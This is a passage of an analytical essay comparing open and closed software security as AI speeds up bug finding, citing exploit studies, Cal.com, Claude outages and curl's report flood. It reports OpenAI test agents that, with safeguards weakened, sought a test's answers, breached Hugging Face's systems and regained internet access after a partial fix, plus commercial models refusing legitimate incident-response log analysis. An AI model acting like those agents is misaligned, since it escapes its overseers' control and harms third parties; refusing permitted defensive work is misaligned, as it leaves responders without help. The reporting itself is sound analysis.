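|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times faster | 100 | 63% | 37 |
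| 1,000 times faster | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Fewer than 0.1 |

Faster search for everyone helps the attacker at first. The advantage shifts to the defender only when the defender has found nearly every bug. Hiding the source from Paddy, the attacker, would help Brian, the defender, but would not be enough in the middle of the table. With λ = 5, Paddy would still have about seven unknown bugs when search is a hundred times faster.

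The good outcome in the last row depends on generous assumptions: Brian repairs hundreds of thousands of bugs in a year, programmers add no new ones in the meantime, and both men have equally good tools. If Paddy's search alone becomes a hundred times faster, he finds 100 bugs and Brian has missed 99 of them. On the other hand, the example assumes that different testers find different bugs. If both men use the same AI model and it tends to find the same bugs each time, Brian can find and fix the ones Paddy would find with far less work, as long as he runs it first.

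### Exploits from patches, with and without source code

All of this depends on λ, the factor by which hiding the code slows a search. AI may be reducing λ for programs that vendors distribute, because a model can analyse the compiled file. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits when its models are seen as capable. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how well Claude models could turn a security patch into an attack on machines that had not yet installed it. They ran the models without internet access and switched off the safeguards on the publicly available ones.

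One set of tests used 18 patches to the JavaScript engine in Firefox, Mozilla's open-source browser. The other used 21 flaws in the closed-source Windows kernel. In both sets, a model first had to trigger the flaw and crash the program, then build a working exploit. The table shows the results for Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, over three attempts per flaw at each stage.

| | Firefox | Windows |
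|---|---|---|
| What the model received | The source code of the patch, the component's name, a severity rating and compiled versions from before and after | Compiled versions from before and after, function names, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a comparison of the versions and Microsoft's advisory |
| Flaws it could trigger | 14 of 18 | 18 of 21 |
| Time to trigger them | First in 12 minutes, all in about 3 hours | First in 31 minutes, all within 6 hours |
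| What counted as an exploit | Reading a secret file that JavaScript should not be able to reach | Turning an ordinary user into one with full control of the machine |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Cost | Not reported | About $2,200 for the crashes and $15,700 for the exploits |

On Firefox, Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. An attacker who started when Mozilla published the fix for the first flaw it exploited would have had a working exploit 18 days before users could install the patched release. Opus 4.8, a weaker model, produced two exploits, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each, and the other two models produced none. Mythos Preview was also more consistent. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the crash test 50 times per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each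 did so on only one.

The weaker models could often crash Windows, but none gained full control. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each triggered 13 of the 21 flaws, and Opus 4.8 triggered 15. Mythos Preview's eight successful exploits cost about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. Xiao and colleagues estimate that it would have finished all eight exploits before any computer on Microsoft's managed update service had received the patches.

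The experiment can't establish that source code hardly matters, even though the results were close (eight out of 18 and eight out of 21), because the Windows and Firefox tests differed in more than access to source code. The Windows tests came with an official advisory and the Firefox tests didn't. The Windows attacker already had an account on the machine, while the Firefox exploits worked against a standalone version of the JavaScript engine and would need further steps to take over a real browser. Xiao and colleagues also list the source of each Firefox patch among the materials, but not the rest of the browser's source, so the "open" tests did not give the model everything that an attacker could download. A clean test would use the same flaws twice, once with the source and once without.

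The Windows results show that withholding source code no longer prevents a leading model from working out what a patch fixed and how to exploit it. Xiao and colleagues still regard compiled code as substantially harder, and the results offer some support for this, since only Mythos Preview produced a full exploit for Windows, while three weaker models produced at least one for Firefox. But a criminal group could easily afford $2,000 per exploit.

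Searching for an unknown flaw is a different task, because there is no patch to show where the flaw is. The experiment provides little evidence about that task, and none about hosted services, whose compiled programs never leave the vendor. In *Is open source more secure at the current level of AI?*, a post to a Linux mailing list, Brennen (2026) regards any program that a vendor distributes as effectively open source now that AI can read compiled code. Brennen expects closed programs to be safer only for a short period, but hosted services to remain much better protected. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the evidence from Windows.

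### Cal.com's decision

On 14 April 2026 the scheduling company Cal.com announced that it would close its source code, which it had published for five years. Pumfleet, its chief executive, gave security as the only reason. The argument rests on several claims, which are best answered separately.

Even companies that disagree with Cal.com's decision accept its premise that AI has made attacks cheaper. Discourse (2026), which makes open-source forum software and hosts it for customers, replied that its team had used AI to find a very large number of hidden security problems in recent months. One monthly release contained fixes for 50 of them. A full scan costs Discourse about $2,000 at list price, or about $50 on a subscription that it describes as heavily subsidised. The year before, it spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside security scans.

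Pumfleet next infers that hiding the code will make weaknesses harder to find. Discourse answers that AI can also search compiled programs and probe a running service from outside, and that a web application sends much of its code to every visitor's browser anyway. The point about browsers is sound, but attackers can't download any form of the code that runs only on Cal.com's servers. The Windows results therefore don't apply to that code, and Discourse itself grants that closing a repository may hide some server-side details. Anyone can find some access-control flaws, such as a page that shows one customer another's bookings, by trying the right request, but others are much easier to spot in the source.

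According to the blog WhyOps, the company Gecko Security used an AI tool to find critical access-control flaws that allowed complete account takeover in Cal.com's hosted service, and published them in January 2026. Cal.com's code was still open then, so the episode supports Cal.com's fear that AI would find serious problems. It also shows that an open project can benefit when the person who finds the problems wants them fixed.

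Pumfleet claims that competing AI scanners each find different vulnerabilities, so no single scanner can show that a company's code is secure. This is another case of Anderson's many-bugs problem, because an attacker using a different scanner may find the one flaw the vendor missed. Discourse tries to make its own scans more reliable by having an AI agent demonstrate each suspected flaw in a working copy of the forum before a person looks at it. That removes false alarms, but it can't reveal flaws the scanner overlooked. If scanners do differ this much, a company has good reason to fear publishing its code, but also to want outsiders to run as many scanners as possible on its behalf.

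Pumfleet cites a 27-year-old vulnerability that AI found in "the BSD kernel" as an example of the danger. It's FOSS points out that the bug was actually in OpenBSD, one of several BSD operating systems, and that its developers have since patched it. The case is awkward for both sides, because decades of public access to the code had not exposed the bug, but the developers could fix it once AI found it. We can't tell from this case whether a closed operating system of the same age has fewer such bugs.

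How much code Cal.com hid is also unclear. It released a version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, under the permissive MIT licence. Pumfleet writes that the production code has diverged significantly from Cal.diy, with major rewrites of the systems that handle logins and data. Attackers can still study any code the two versions share. If the rewrites were already private before April, as It's FOSS suggests, the announcement did less to hide the most sensitive code than it seemed to. Discourse suspects that the real motives were competitors, investors and demanding contributors, but it offers no evidence specific to Cal.com.

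A month later, Pumfleet made a stronger argument in a public discussion with the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale. He said that Cal.com had no access to Mythos and so could not defend itself properly against a model that might be able to break its code, according to the transcript on the executive's blog (apenwarr, *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, 2026). Anderson's result assumes that attackers and defenders benefit equally from better tools, but Cal.com feared that attackers would have better tools than it did. Closing the code could make sense as a temporary measure until the company can use tools as good as the attackers'. Pumfleet's statement says that Cal.com hopes to return to open source one day.

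Tailscale's chief executive was more optimistic. He argued that most software has never had a security review and that AI can now check every change as programmers make it, so software should gradually become harder to attack. He thought Anthropic's limited release of Mythos had given defenders time to fix their code first. His view matches the last row of the table above, where the defender finds nearly everything, but he admitted that getting everyone to care about security would be a stretch. He also expected the best models to become very expensive, and suggested that people who can't afford them keep their software off the public internet.

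Discourse argues that closing code mainly reduces the number of defenders. Its figures support this less than they appear to, because its team found those 50 problems with scans that a closed company could run on its own code for the same price. Discourse says that public code made the search more urgent, because a company that expects attackers to read its code has a reason to search it first. Cal.com may well have made its server code harder to attack for now, provided it searches and repairs that code as diligently as it would have in public, but its customers can no longer check whether it does.

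## What makes a system repairable

Finding a flaw protects people only once the machines running the flawed code have a fix. A system is repairable to the extent that the people who depend on it can get a fix made and installed, either by themselves or through others they choose. The council could repair vLLM even if none of its staff could program, because it could hire a contractor, but nobody it could hire outside Anthropic could repair Claude.

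Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) presents openness as an advantage in repair. Hugging Face hosts open models and datasets, so it benefits if readers agree. It describes software security as a race through four stages: detection, verification, coordination and patch propagation. A community can share each stage in an open project, while a single vendor handles all four in a closed one. Hugging Face calls this reliance on one vendor a single point of failure because no other organisation can see or fix the code.

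### From noticing a fault to checking the fix

Detection means noticing that something is wrong. Verification means reproducing the fault and finding its cause. Coordination means writing the fix, warning other affected projects and agreeing when to publish. Patch propagation means getting the fix onto users' machines. The repair loop adds a fifth stage, checking that the installed fix works. This is needed because a fix can be incomplete, as SGLang's first fixes for ShadowMQ were, or can fail to reach the version people run.

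| Stage | What a person needs | Open-source server, such as vLLM | Closed hosted service, such as Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A running copy, or the code | Users, researchers and maintainers | Users notice symptoms, and the vendor also has its logs and code |
| Verification | Code, logs and a machine to test on | Anyone with the skill | The vendor |
| Coordination | The legal right to change the code, and contact with others affected | Anyone may write a fix, and maintainers decide whether to accept it | The vendor |
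| Patch propagation | A channel that users trust | Maintainers release the fix and each user installs it | The vendor, with no work for customers |
| Checking the installed fix | The fixed version and a way to trigger the old fault | Anyone who runs the server | The vendor, though customers can repeat a request that used to fail if the terms allow it |

A closed program that customers install themselves falls between these two. A skilled customer may find the cause of a fault by analysing the compiled file, but usually has neither the right nor a channel to distribute a corrected version.

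Hugging Face is right that outsiders can do more of this work on open software, but they may not, since a project's few maintainers may already have a long queue of reports. A hosted vendor can distribute patches faster because it can update its own servers without waiting for thousands of administrators. Hugging Face also warns that companies that reward engineers for the number of features they ship may introduce flaws into closed code faster by using AI. That is plausible, but Hugging Face gives no figures, and open projects can also accept careless AI-written code.

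### Seeing, changing and repairing

Transparency lets people see how a component works, which helps with detection and verification but may not allow them to repair it. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts, so a customer could spot an instruction that causes bad answers, but only Anthropic could remove it. Readers of source-available code may likewise have no right to correct a faulty line.

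Being able to change a component is not enough either. The council can edit its copy of vLLM tonight, but unless the upstream project accepts the change, the council will have to reapply it to every new version, and all other users will still have the flaw. An engineer can rebuild NVIDIA's open kernel modules, but that won't fix a fault in the closed firmware below them. Anyone can train published weights further, but they won't know which weights caused a wrong answer.

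A contract or a law may require the vendor of a closed system to repair it. The customer then has a legal remedy if the vendor doesn't make the repair, but still has to wait for the vendor.

### How long users are exposed

Let A be the time at which an attacker has a working exploit and D the time at which a user has installed the fix, both counted from the same moment. The user is exposed for

max(0, D − A).

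If an exploit appears at hour 30 and the user installs the fix at hour 50, the user is exposed for 20 hours. A user who installs the fix before the exploit appears is not exposed.

Defenders seldom know A, but they can estimate the chance that an exploit exists by a given hour. Adding up that chance for every hour until the fix gives the expected exposure:

E[max(0, D − A)] = ∫₀ᴰ P(A ≤ t) dt.

Suppose an exploit is equally likely to appear at any moment in the first 100 hours. If the repair takes D hours, and D is at most 100, the expected exposure is D²/200 hours. That is 32 hours if D is 80 and 8 hours if D is 40. Halving the repair time cuts the expected exposure to a quarter because a faster repair makes exposure both less likely and shorter when it happens.

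Repairability affects D, while secrecy is an attempt to delay A. D and A can interact, since publishing a fix may help attackers build an exploit sooner. D also differs from user to user, so a vendor's release date is a poor guide to D for someone who installs updates once a month. The measure counts hours and leaves out both damage and workarounds. For example, a council that switches off image uploads may be safe long before it has a fix.

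### One bug in three servers

Three hypothetical inference servers have the same flaw in how they handle damaged image files. The first is open source, the second is a closed program that customers install, and the third runs inside a closed hosted service. At hour 0, a damaged file crashes each of them by accident. The hours below are invented.

| Hours after the first crash | Open-source server | Closed server, installed locally | Closed hosted service |
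|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's engineers receive the evidence | 6 | 120 | 1 |
| They confirm the flaw | 18 | 144 | 4 |
| They finish the fix | 42 | 240 | 16 |
| They release it | 48 | 600 | 18 |
| The council's requests run on fixed software (D) | 96 | 624 | 24 |
| Someone checks that the fix works | 97 | 625 | 25 |
| An attacker has an exploit (A) | 58 | 200 | 200 |
| Exposure of the council | 38 | 424 | 0 |

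When the open-source server crashes at a university, an engineer there traces the fault in the source code, reports it privately and corrects the university's own copy at hour 12. The council learns of the flaw only from the public release and takes two days to test and install the new version. Meanwhile, an attacker studies the fix and has an exploit ten hours after the release. This pace is realistic, given how quickly Mythos Preview turned Firefox patches into exploits. The university is never exposed to the exploit because it had already fixed its copy.

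With the installed closed server, the customer whose machine crashed opens a support ticket. An engineer sees it five days later, and the fix then waits for the next scheduled release. An attacker independently finds the flaw at hour 200. The council can turn off image handling, but it can't speed up the release, however much money or skill it has.

The hosted vendor is the fastest of the three because the crash sets off an alarm on its own machines, and the vendor has the logs, the code and the servers. Outsiders never see the patch, so attackers can't study it.

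Small changes would alter the order. If the council had installed the open fix within ten hours, it would have had no exposure. If the attacker had needed 700 hours to find the flaw in the installed closed server, secrecy would have protected even that vendor's customers. A hosted vendor that missed its own alarm could have been the slowest.

### Outsiders who correct open models

An open-weight model comes with code and configuration files that can contain ordinary bugs. One such file is the chat template, which arranges a conversation in the format the model learned during training. If the template is wrong, the model may give worse answers or fail to stop generating text, even though nothing is wrong with its weights.

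Unsloth, a company that makes software for fine-tuning open models, has found several faults of this kind. In March 2024 it reported eight errors in published versions of Google's Gemma, many of them small mistakes in arithmetic. Several versions of the code were public, so Unsloth could compare their results. In January 2025 it corrected the chat template and related files for Microsoft's Phi-4, and Microsoft adopted the corrections.

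Unsloth has a commercial interest in showing that it can fix faulty files, but anyone with the files could check its work. Unsloth could also publish a corrected copy without waiting for Microsoft. People who had already downloaded the faulty files still had the fault until they replaced them.

### Faults that only the vendor could diagnose

In early August 2025, Claude users began to complain of worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. It found three separate bugs in its infrastructure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters into some answers and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.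 Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

The users had completed the first stage of the repair loop but could go no further. They couldn't see which server had handled a request, so they couldn't tell a fault at Anthropic from a badly worded question or bad luck. About three weeks passed before Anthropic began to investigate. It then rolled back one of the faulty changes on 2 September and fixed the routing of requests on 4 September, according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues*.

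Even a hosted fix doesn't always reach everyone at once. The routing fix took until 16 September to reach all customers using Claude through Google's cloud, and until 18 September to reach all those using Amazon's. Anthropic had marked the incident as resolved on 17 September in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

The following spring, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the symptoms varied widely because Anthropic had made three unrelated changes that affected different users at different times. The changes did not affect the model's weights. On 4 March Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, and it reversed the change on 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality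 controls*.

Another change, on 26 March, was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that this made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The third change was to the harness's prompt. Anthropic had corrected all three by 20 April.

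Claude Code's source leaked in the middle of these complaints, and someone who read it might have found the bug. But they would have had no right to publish a corrected version, and most users would have had good reason not to install one from a stranger.

These faults lowered quality without letting anyone break in, but customers would also have had to wait for Anthropic to fix a security flaw in the same layers. The explanations come from Anthropic, and customers can't check them. Self-hosting would not guarantee better results. A council with a faulty chat template could get poor answers for months if nobody there knew what good ones looked like.

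### Withdrawn and abandoned products

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the government had received reports of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limit what Fable will do in cyberattacks.

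For 19 days, customers who had built a product on either model could neither use the model nor do anything about the fault that led to its withdrawal. If the council had built its assistant on Fable 5, it would have had to switch models, whereas it would still have had its own copy of an open-weight model. But if the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials feared, it was valuable to be able to withdraw Fable everywhere at once, which nobody can do with weights that people have already downloaded.

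When a vendor stops supporting a closed product, D may never arrive. Hugging Face says that most old firmware and embedded code is closed, unmaintained and available only as compiled files, which AI is making easier to read. It gives no source for "most", but the combination is dangerous because attackers gain a better tool while users have nobody to ask for a fix. Once NVIDIA stopped issuing fixes for its proprietary driver, the council would face this problem with its oldest graphics chips, which need that driver.

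Open code can also go unrepaired. One flaw remained unfixed in Sarathi-Serve for months after it had been fixed in vLLM. Until somebody acted, Sarathi-Serve's users were as exposed as those of a neglected closed program, but any of them could have adapted vLLM's public fix.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Their recorded actions ran from 9 to 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

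Hugging Face did not yet know that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off, and the agents went looking for the answers to the test. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a fuller account from August, attributes most of the attack to an internal research model about the same size as Sol.

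Hugging Face detected the break-in with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and its team ended the attack by cutting off network access. The response may have been slow at first. The agents had spread through several internal systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

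The team then had to work out what the agents had done, including which credentials they had touched, from more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoys. It first sent the logs to leading models from commercial providers, which it did not name. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards, Hugging Face wrote, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

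The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The team estimated that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials in the logs also stayed within the company. Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials.

Hugging Face was itself a hosted vendor to its users, though. They could replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, as it advised, but only Hugging Face could repair the platform.

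OpenAI took longer to notice. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. The people who handled a related incident on 5 July did not understand the extent of the problem. They blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt Artifactory, the package server that the agents had misused. OpenAI then resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet by another route. The repair had fixed the faults OpenAI knew about, but evidently nobody had confirmed that the agents were contained.

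OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. When OpenAI called the next day to ask for help cancelling stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach.

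OpenAI was also a customer waiting for a repair. It could rebuild its own installation of Artifactory, but it reported the underlying flaws to the maker, JFrog. By 28 July JFrog had published a version whose release notes credited OpenAI with reporting eight flaws, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*.

### What the refusals say about open models

In response to the refusals, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that relying on closed models during an attack is dangerous, because they may refuse to examine malicious files or the provider may flag the account. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the safeguards had impaired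 defence. Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, calls the episode a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier.

The incident supports the narrower claim that Hugging Face benefited from running a model itself, where no provider could refuse the work, though attackers can also download and run GLM-5.2. Hugging Face did not need to read or repair the model's code, so the case adds little to the company's April argument about sharing repairs across a community. The incident also does not show that safeguards fail to stop attackers, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened them for the test. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

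OpenMined, a non-profit that develops technology for sharing data privately, says in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* that the provider's model was capable of the analysis, but the provider refused because it couldn't tell that the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems. OpenMined proposes that such requests carry verifiable information about who is asking, where the data came from and why they need the analysis. The proposal would promote OpenMined's own technology, and it would have to withstand an attacker who had already stolen the defender's credentials.

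Closed vendors respond by offering vetted access, which gives approved defenders models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the incident and urged other defenders to apply. By November it offered one level of access for defensive work, such as investigating incidents, and another for simulated attacks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Google had begun to offer vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*).

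Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives defenders access that Anthropic still controls. Its lowest tier, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis and is open to both individuals and organisations. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. It requires most participants to let it retain their data, warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work, and can withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees violations of its policies. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes a security practitioner whose work Claude had blocked and who received approval a few days after applying.

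A defender who applied for vetted access only after discovering an attack could lose two of the most important days. The council could avoid that delay by applying now. Vetted access would probably have solved most of Hugging Face's problem in July, but the logs and credentials would still have left the company. Running a model locally keeps them inside, but requires suitable hardware. In a comment on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether organisations without a large GPU server could do the same, and another replied that four of NVIDIA's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough.

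## Do outsiders inspect open code?

Anyone may search an open-source component for faults, but the repair loop doesn't start until somebody does. Eric Raymond, a programmer who in the 1990s studied how volunteers around the world built Linux, made the best-known argument that people will look. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, he summed it up as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's Law, after Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds.

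### The claim and its premises

In Raymond's fuller version, a project with enough testers and co-developers will quickly pin down almost every problem, and somebody will find the fix obvious. He argues that people use a program in different ways and bring different tools to it, so a bug that baffles one person may be easy for another. They can also work in parallel, because each needs to talk only to the project's coordinator.

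When applied to security, the claim depends on four premises: outsiders look at the code, they can recognise a flaw, they report it to the maintainers instead of keeping, selling or using it, and someone then acts on the report.

Raymond's main evidence was that Linux ran for months or years without crashing, even though so many people were changing it. This is decent evidence about bugs that disrupt users, but not about security flaws, which ordinary use seldom reveals. Torvalds corrected Raymond, pointing out that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and added that "finding it is the bigger challenge".

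### Heartbleed and the XZ backdoor

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. At the end of 2011 the project accepted a small feature for checking that a connection was still alive, and the one person who reviewed it overlooked a missing length check. The bug, later called Heartbleed, let strangers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. It was released in March 2012 and remained in OpenSSL until April 2014.

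Companies worldwide relied on OpenSSL, but it had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Few competent people were inspecting its code. Once people did look, the rest of the argument for open code held. Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish testing company Codenomicon independently found and reported the Heartbleed flaw, and OpenSSL released a fix about a week after Mehta's report.

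Heartbleed shows that thousands of companies can each assume that another has reviewed the code. It doesn't show that a closed library would have been safer, since a closed vendor's programmers could have forgotten the same bounds check. Codenomicon found the flaw with a tool that tests running programs from outside and so also works on closed software.

XZ Utils is a compression library that most Linux systems include. In early 2024, a contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had sent useful changes for about two years and become a co-maintainer, hid a backdoor in it. On affected systems, anyone with the right secret key could have run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March, about five weeks after the first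 malicious release. Security Boulevard's *Why NTIA Support of Open-Source AI is Good for Security* cites the incident as evidence for openness, because an outsider caught the backdoor before it had spread widely.

Freund, though, found the backdoor while investigating a performance problem, not while reviewing XZ. Reading the public repository would probably have revealed nothing, because the attacker put the script that activated the backdoor only in the release packages and disguised the rest as test files. Openness did help him find the cause, because he could take apart all the software on his machine. A customer who noticed the same delay in a closed product could have done little more than complain to the vendor.

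Open development also gave Jia Tan a way in. An attacker targeting a closed vendor has to get hired or break in, but closed vendors are compromised too. By September 2019 attackers were inside SolarWinds, which makes closed network-management software. Its updates carried their backdoor from March 2020, and FireEye, a customer, discovered the attack only in December, after noticing an intrusion into its own network. An outsider caught the attack in both cases. These two cases don't show how many backdoors remain unnoticed in open or closed code.

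### How long flaws survive

Researchers can measure how quickly people normally find flaws in open code by tracing a known flaw to the change that introduced it and counting the time until the fix. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) did this for 11 open-source projects in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*. Flaws lasted four years on average, according to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*, but project averages ranged from about two years for Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, to about seven for OpenSSL. The researchers also found that fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with malformed input, had not significantly reduced how long memory flaws lasted.

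Other open projects have similar or worse figures. Flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, were about eight years old on average when found, according to *more views on curl vulnerabilities* by its founder, Stenberg (2025). *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports that flaws in open-source packages are lasting longer even though the communities around them may be more active.

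Linux offers a rough test of the objection to Raymond. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 bugs in its kernel and found that they lasted 2.1 years on average. The median was only 0.7 years, according to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?*. Qu counted bugs of every kind, most of which probably don't affect security. An analysis from 2010, which kees (2016) later updated in *Security bug lifetime*, put the average for security flaws alone at about five years. The periods and methods differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if users run into ordinary bugs quickly and security flaws rarely.

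All these studies count only flaws that somebody found. A successful hunt for old flaws therefore raises the average age of the flaws they count, even though the code is getting safer. Most of the studies also measure a flaw's age only up to the fix, although users remain at risk until they install it, as *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) points out.

There is no good equivalent for closed software, because the method needs a full history of changes and closed vendors keep theirs private. The nearest figure is in GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), which cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that zero-days typically go undetected for five years, but RAND's sample mixed open and closed products. GitHub's own figure for open-source packages was about four years, and it warns that its method probably makes flaws look older than they are. These figures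 do not support a claim that flaws last longer in either open or closed code.

Project Glasswing provides some indirect evidence about closed code. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to let selected organisations search their own software with Mythos Preview before similar models became widely available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic sells the model and chose the examples. Even so, much of this code had been available only to the vendors' own staff, who had evidently missed many flaws.

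### Machine-written reports

Stenberg has published detailed accounts of how AI affected curl, which he estimates has perhaps thirty billion installations. The project used to run a bug bounty, which paid people who reported flaws. In 2025 it received a flood of long, confident reports, written by language models, about flaws that did not exist. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, complained that these reports exhausted the maintainers. He began to ask reporters whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN. People he banned could return under a new name the next day. The project ended the bounty at the start of February 2026.

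The reports were much better from March. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), false reports had stopped being a problem, although reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The maintainers confirmed 15–16% of all reports as vulnerabilities, slightly more than before the flood, and many of the others described real bugs. Better models are a likelier cause than the end of payments. Ending the payments may have discouraged careless reporters, but it can't explain the same trend that more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, described to Stenberg.

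The improvement made the maintainers' work harder in one respect, because they could no longer dismiss most reports at a glance. Curl received 18 reports on one day in May, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*). For each report, someone has to check the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared and draft an advisory. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, writes that this work took up almost all his days and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. He may have a reason to emphasise the workload, because he wants companies that use curl to pay for support contracts, but his figures for incoming reports fit what other projects describe.

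Stenberg was less impressed by Mythos. In May someone with access to the model scanned curl for him and sent a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and the other was an ordinary bug. Earlier AI tools had led to between two and three hundred fixes in curl. Stenberg (2026) concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. He conceded that curl was only one project and that other tools had already searched it thoroughly.

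That verdict now needs some revision. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic found one of the worst flaws in curl for years, using the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects. In rare conditions, a malicious server could have run its own code on a machine that was uploading a file. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. That release fixed it and 21 lesser flaws. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that a curl maintainer enrolled the project for repeated scans at the end of October, and that the service sent its first automated email on 5 November.

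FFmpeg, a largely volunteer project whose code handles video in many programs, had a different dispute with Google in late 2025. Google's AI agent Big Sleep had reported a real flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for a video format from 1990s computer games. The maintainers fixed it, but objected that one of the world's richest companies was sending volunteers reports of flaws in obscure code, with a deadline for publication but no patch or money. Google's defenders replied that attackers don't care how old a format is, as long as they can get a program to open the file. Both sides had a point, because the flaw was worth fixing and Google was much better able to fix it than the volunteers were.

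curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg reports no harm from the pause so far. Since 26 October they have handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, hoping that others will share the work. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. Linux is under similar pressure. A typical kernel release used to fix about 500 flaws with CVE records, but version 7.2 fixed more than 1,500, according to *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026).

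### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic has also used its models to search open-source projects, and it publishes a dashboard with a running count of what happens to the results (Anthropic, 2026; last updated 2 November).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,752 (serious ones only, a few by Anthropic) | 6,376 |
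| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
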